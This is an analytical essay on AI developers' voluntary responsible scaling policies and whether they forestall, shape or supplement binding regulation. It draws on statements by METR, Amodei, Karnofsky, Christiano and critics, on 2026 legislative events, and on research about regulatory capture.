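METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains how voluntary policies could lead to law. Several developers would adopt policies within months, outsiders would compare and criticise those policies, and the developers would work out the practical details by running tests. Governments could then draw on tested practices and hire people who had used them. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the developers had set for themselves.

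METR also wrote that it did not intend the policies as "a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It edited that paragraph on 26 October 2023, a month after publishing the post, because even sympathetic readers worried that people would mistake the proposal for an alternative to law. An earlier wording, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. METR was probably clarifying its view rather than changing it.

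Anthropic's chief executive made the same case to governments at Bletchley. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) called responsible scaling policies "a prototype" for regulation. He hoped legislators would take the best parts of several companies' policies and build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". He did not want them to copy Anthropic's policy word for word, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly had flaws.

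Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. That took more effort than signing a pledge at the White House, and it suggests that Anthropic took the policy seriously. Anthropic's later lobbying is better evidence of whether it wanted a law, and that evidence is mixed. California's SB 53, which the company endorsed in 2025, requires no independent audits, so it was weaker than what Amodei had described. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for something stronger, a federal testing regime that could block a model's release.

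### Would governments use the policies as a reason to wait?

Karnofsky (2023) raised this objection to his own proposal in *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that "governments may refrain from regulation" because of the policies (replacement), or write them into law instead of doing something more ambitious (dilution). He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

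He did not oppose binding rules. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on making AI more capable. He thought an American statute that halted the largest training runs would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. But he would have opposed a pause that relied on executive orders, patchy enforcement and the goodwill of the next president. He supported voluntary policies partly because people who disagreed about the danger might still agree to pause under stated conditions. He also thought good regulation was hard to design and someone had to try a first version.

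Karnofsky answered the objection by arguing that if the public strongly supports rules tougher than companies want, legislators will treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Without that support, he argued, no tough law would pass anyway, so a voluntary policy is better than nothing.

The economic model of forestalling gives a different answer for the first situation, because in the model a strong enough pledge can stop even a campaign that would otherwise be sure to win. Karnofsky also left out intermediate cases, where legislators can pass something but opponents can still influence what it contains. In California, for example, Newsom vetoed the tougher SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53. Illinois came closer to Karnofsky's first situation, since its legislators took the frameworks as given and added yearly audits.

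Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre to which ARC Evals belonged, was more optimistic. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that the policies would make effective regulation more likely by giving legislators information about existing practices and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made regulation harder. He admitted he was not an expert on this and was relying partly on people who knew more about policy.

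Christiano added that he had mostly seen people propose the policies when the likely alternative was less action. That was a fair description of Washington in 2023, but less true of Brussels, where France, Germany and Italy would soon propose codes of conduct instead of statutory duties.

### The critics' case

Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, thought the policies would mislead legislators. In *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) compared them with safety rules in other dangerous industries. American regulators require a nuclear reactor design to have an estimated chance of core damage of at most one in 10,000 per year. Anthropic called certain dangers "unlikely" in its policy without giving a number, and Campos pointed out that there is a huge difference between one in ten and one in a thousand.

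He argued that without numbers, a legislator would struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one. He expected companies to push for weak ones by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation, and he expected policymakers to agree because the policies seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. He proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each one with a warning that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

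He also doubted that weak rules would become strong ones quickly enough. Aviation safety had improved greatly, but it took decades and many crashes. A commenter on his post called this the real disagreement. The commenter agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought that enacting them would make better laws easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new chances to act. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, took a similar view in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), where he called the enactment of good policies "basically necessary as a first step".

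Events so far have partly supported both Campos and the commenter. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, much as Campos feared. But legislators did get more chances, and Illinois used one to pass a stricter law. Whether legislation is moving fast enough depends on how soon the most severe dangers arrive, which is also what the two disagreed about in 2023.

Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, said that opponents were already using the policies against them in conversations with politicians and investors. According to them, Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Their claim is about how the policies were used, and they took part in the conversations themselves, but they did not name any politician whose mind the policies had changed.

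They also accused supporters of the policies of lying, because many of those supporters privately thought that development should stop altogether. One reader answered that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if it has a better chance of passing. That is a fair reply to the charge of dishonesty, but a successful campaign for $15 might still make $20 less likely.

### Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic

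Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the revision that removed its promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he looked back at what he had originally wanted. He listed three goals:

- Developers would work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of a standard they had published would be embarrassing.
- Practices that companies had tried would feed into later laws.
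- Tests for dangerous abilities would help people agree about the risks.

He said that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. What he said about regulation matches what he wrote in 2023. He had hoped governments would treat the policies as a "floor" if political will was strong, and thought they "might be the best we could get" if it was weak. He therefore did not invent the argument afterwards, although he had a personal stake in Anthropic's success in both years.

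Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory political climate among its reasons for revising its policy in 2026. Karnofsky wrote that he had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models from hackers working for foreign states. He saw no way to do that within about two years without stopping development, perhaps for years, and he didn't think Anthropic should stop alone.

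This makes the revision weaker evidence that a lack of regulation causes companies to drop their pledges. Some connection remains, because Karnofsky allowed that slowing down might make sense if the rest of the industry did the same, and a law could have forced it to.

He also gave an example of the policy changing what Anthropic did. The company made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believed it would not have achieved this without something like the policy. The work required cooperation from people in many departments who had other priorities. He was unsure whether it had been worth the effort and thought the policy might have drawn attention away from ordinary security work, doubts that someone writing only to promote the policy would probably have left out.

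His testimony concerns one framework at one company and does not explain why Adobe or Nvidia signed the White House commitments. Internal messages or sworn testimony from people who made those decisions would be much stronger evidence than an employee's recollections.

### What developers asked for in September 2026

OpenAI had already said in its June blueprint that voluntary commitments were not enough. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to slow down. WLRN reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. A company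 could do only the first by itself.

Meta and Nvidia have been more resistant to binding rules. Meta refused to sign the European code, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly objected even to the voluntary review that the White House planned in May. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt, though he said he would accept a federal law. Earlier that year he had accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown in AI development would reduce its sales. Both companies were still willing to sign the voluntary White House accord.

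President Trump found the calls for regulation hard to believe. WLRN reported that on 14 September he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax.

Companies sometimes ask for regulation, usually because they expect it to hurt their competitors more. In 2009 the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the company with the best-known brand. The AI executives who asked for regulation presumably also expected their companies to survive it.

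Their calls also risked little, since Trump could veto any law that Congress passed. In Denicolò's model, a government learns only from conduct that costs a company money. By that standard, OpenAI's training pauses that summer are better evidence of concern, although the company had just suffered a serious security failure.

Senator Josh Hawley suspected that the companies wanted to control the rules. MeriTalk reported that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, he criticised executives for supporting measures that he said would exempt them from antitrust law, let them collaborate and give them a part in writing the regulations. He proposed making companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they design recklessly, with criminal penalties in some cases.

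His antitrust complaint is hard to judge. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so developers who sincerely wanted to slow down together might need an exemption. Campos, one of their critics, suggested in 2023 that companies promise to adopt stricter safeguards if their rivals did too, with government approval for anything that would otherwise break antitrust law. But an exemption could also help large developers protect their profits or keep out newcomers. Much would depend on whether it covered only safety measures and whether a public body supervised it.

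Liability is a better test of Hawley's suspicion, because a company can usually publish a safety plan without serious harm to its business but might lose a great deal in court. Anthropic offered in 2024 to accept liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, while OpenAI asked in 2025 for protection from liability in return for voluntary cooperation with the government.

### Research on regulatory capture

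Hawley was describing what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which an industry gets government to serve its interests at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than developers do. Officials who recognise this gap ask experts for help, but many of those experts work for the companies the officials want to regulate. The paper warns that hasty laws can make capture worse, so a company's support for legislation does not show that it has the public's interests in mind.

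Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The study reports how many of them named each channel of influence:

| Channel | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
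| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Voluntary standards are not listed separately among these six channels, but they could be part of agenda-setting, the most common one, since a pledge gives officials a ready-made list of problems and solutions. Amba Kak's complaint that the White House list left out competition was about this kind of agenda-setting. The study covers opinions from a small group and does not measure how often companies succeeded. Its results are still a useful correction to the debate about pledges, because companies would have many other ways to influence a law even if they had promised nothing.

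### Six explanations compared

A developer might make a pledge for reasons other than forestalling binding regulation. These other explanations lead to different expectations, though some of the expectations overlap.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling law | Companies promise more when a law looks likely and oppose bills that would make their promises binding | OpenAI offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws, then offered more as states legislated. But Anthropic supported a bill that codified its promises, and Microsoft backed licensing |
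| Shaping law | Pledges supply the text of laws, and companies prefer those versions to stricter ones | California and the EU both drew on company frameworks. Anthropic sought a milder SB 1047 |
| Government request | Officials write or host the pledge, and companies with little at stake also sign | White House officials helped to write the 2023 terms, and governments hosted the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord. But Anthropic published its framework before any law required one |
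| Reputation and liability | Companies sign well-publicised pledges, avoid precise wording and keep the promises that outsiders can see | Scores were high for watermarking and low for model-weight security, though secrecy may explain the difference. The 2026 accord says what companies "should" do |
| Coordination among rivals | Companies make promises that depend on what others do, and ask for rules that bind everyone | OpenAI's framework allows changes if a rival is careless. Amodei asked the industry to coordinate. But Karnofsky says this was not a key goal of the original policies |
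| Sincere concern | Companies take costly precautions that no law requires, even when competition is intense | Anthropic built new defences against misuse, and OpenAI paused some training. But leading developers dropped or weakened promises to pause alone |

For the frameworks, the explanation in the second row has the most documentary support. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the principles behind its policy had helped to inform laws in California, New York and the EU, and that it had intended this. GovAI agreed that the frameworks had served as a foundation for regulation in several places. But a company that supplies the text of a statute can help make the law possible or help weaken it.

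The government's role better explains the White House commitments. The administration wanted something to announce while Congress was doing little, and a company that declined an invitation from the president would have looked irresponsible. Apple signed last and then scored poorly on Wang and colleagues' indicators, which fits this explanation but would also fit a company that cared mainly about its reputation.

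Several of these motives can lie behind a single pledge. In 2023 a developer's safety staff may have supported signing to get more testing, its lobbyists to get a milder law, and its chief executive to have a good relationship with the White House. An executive who sincerely thinks AI is dangerous may also want to forestall legislation because they expect legislators to write a bad law. Karnofsky similarly wanted a pause but would have opposed a badly designed one.

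The companies also behaved too differently for one motive to explain all of their actions. Meta signed the voluntary pledges but rejected the European code, so its record fits a strategy of forestalling regulation better than Anthropic's does. Anthropic usually accepted binding rules if it could influence their content. OpenAI is harder to classify because it opposed California's bill in 2024 but asked for federal requirements in 2026, after both the threat of state law and its models' abilities had grown.
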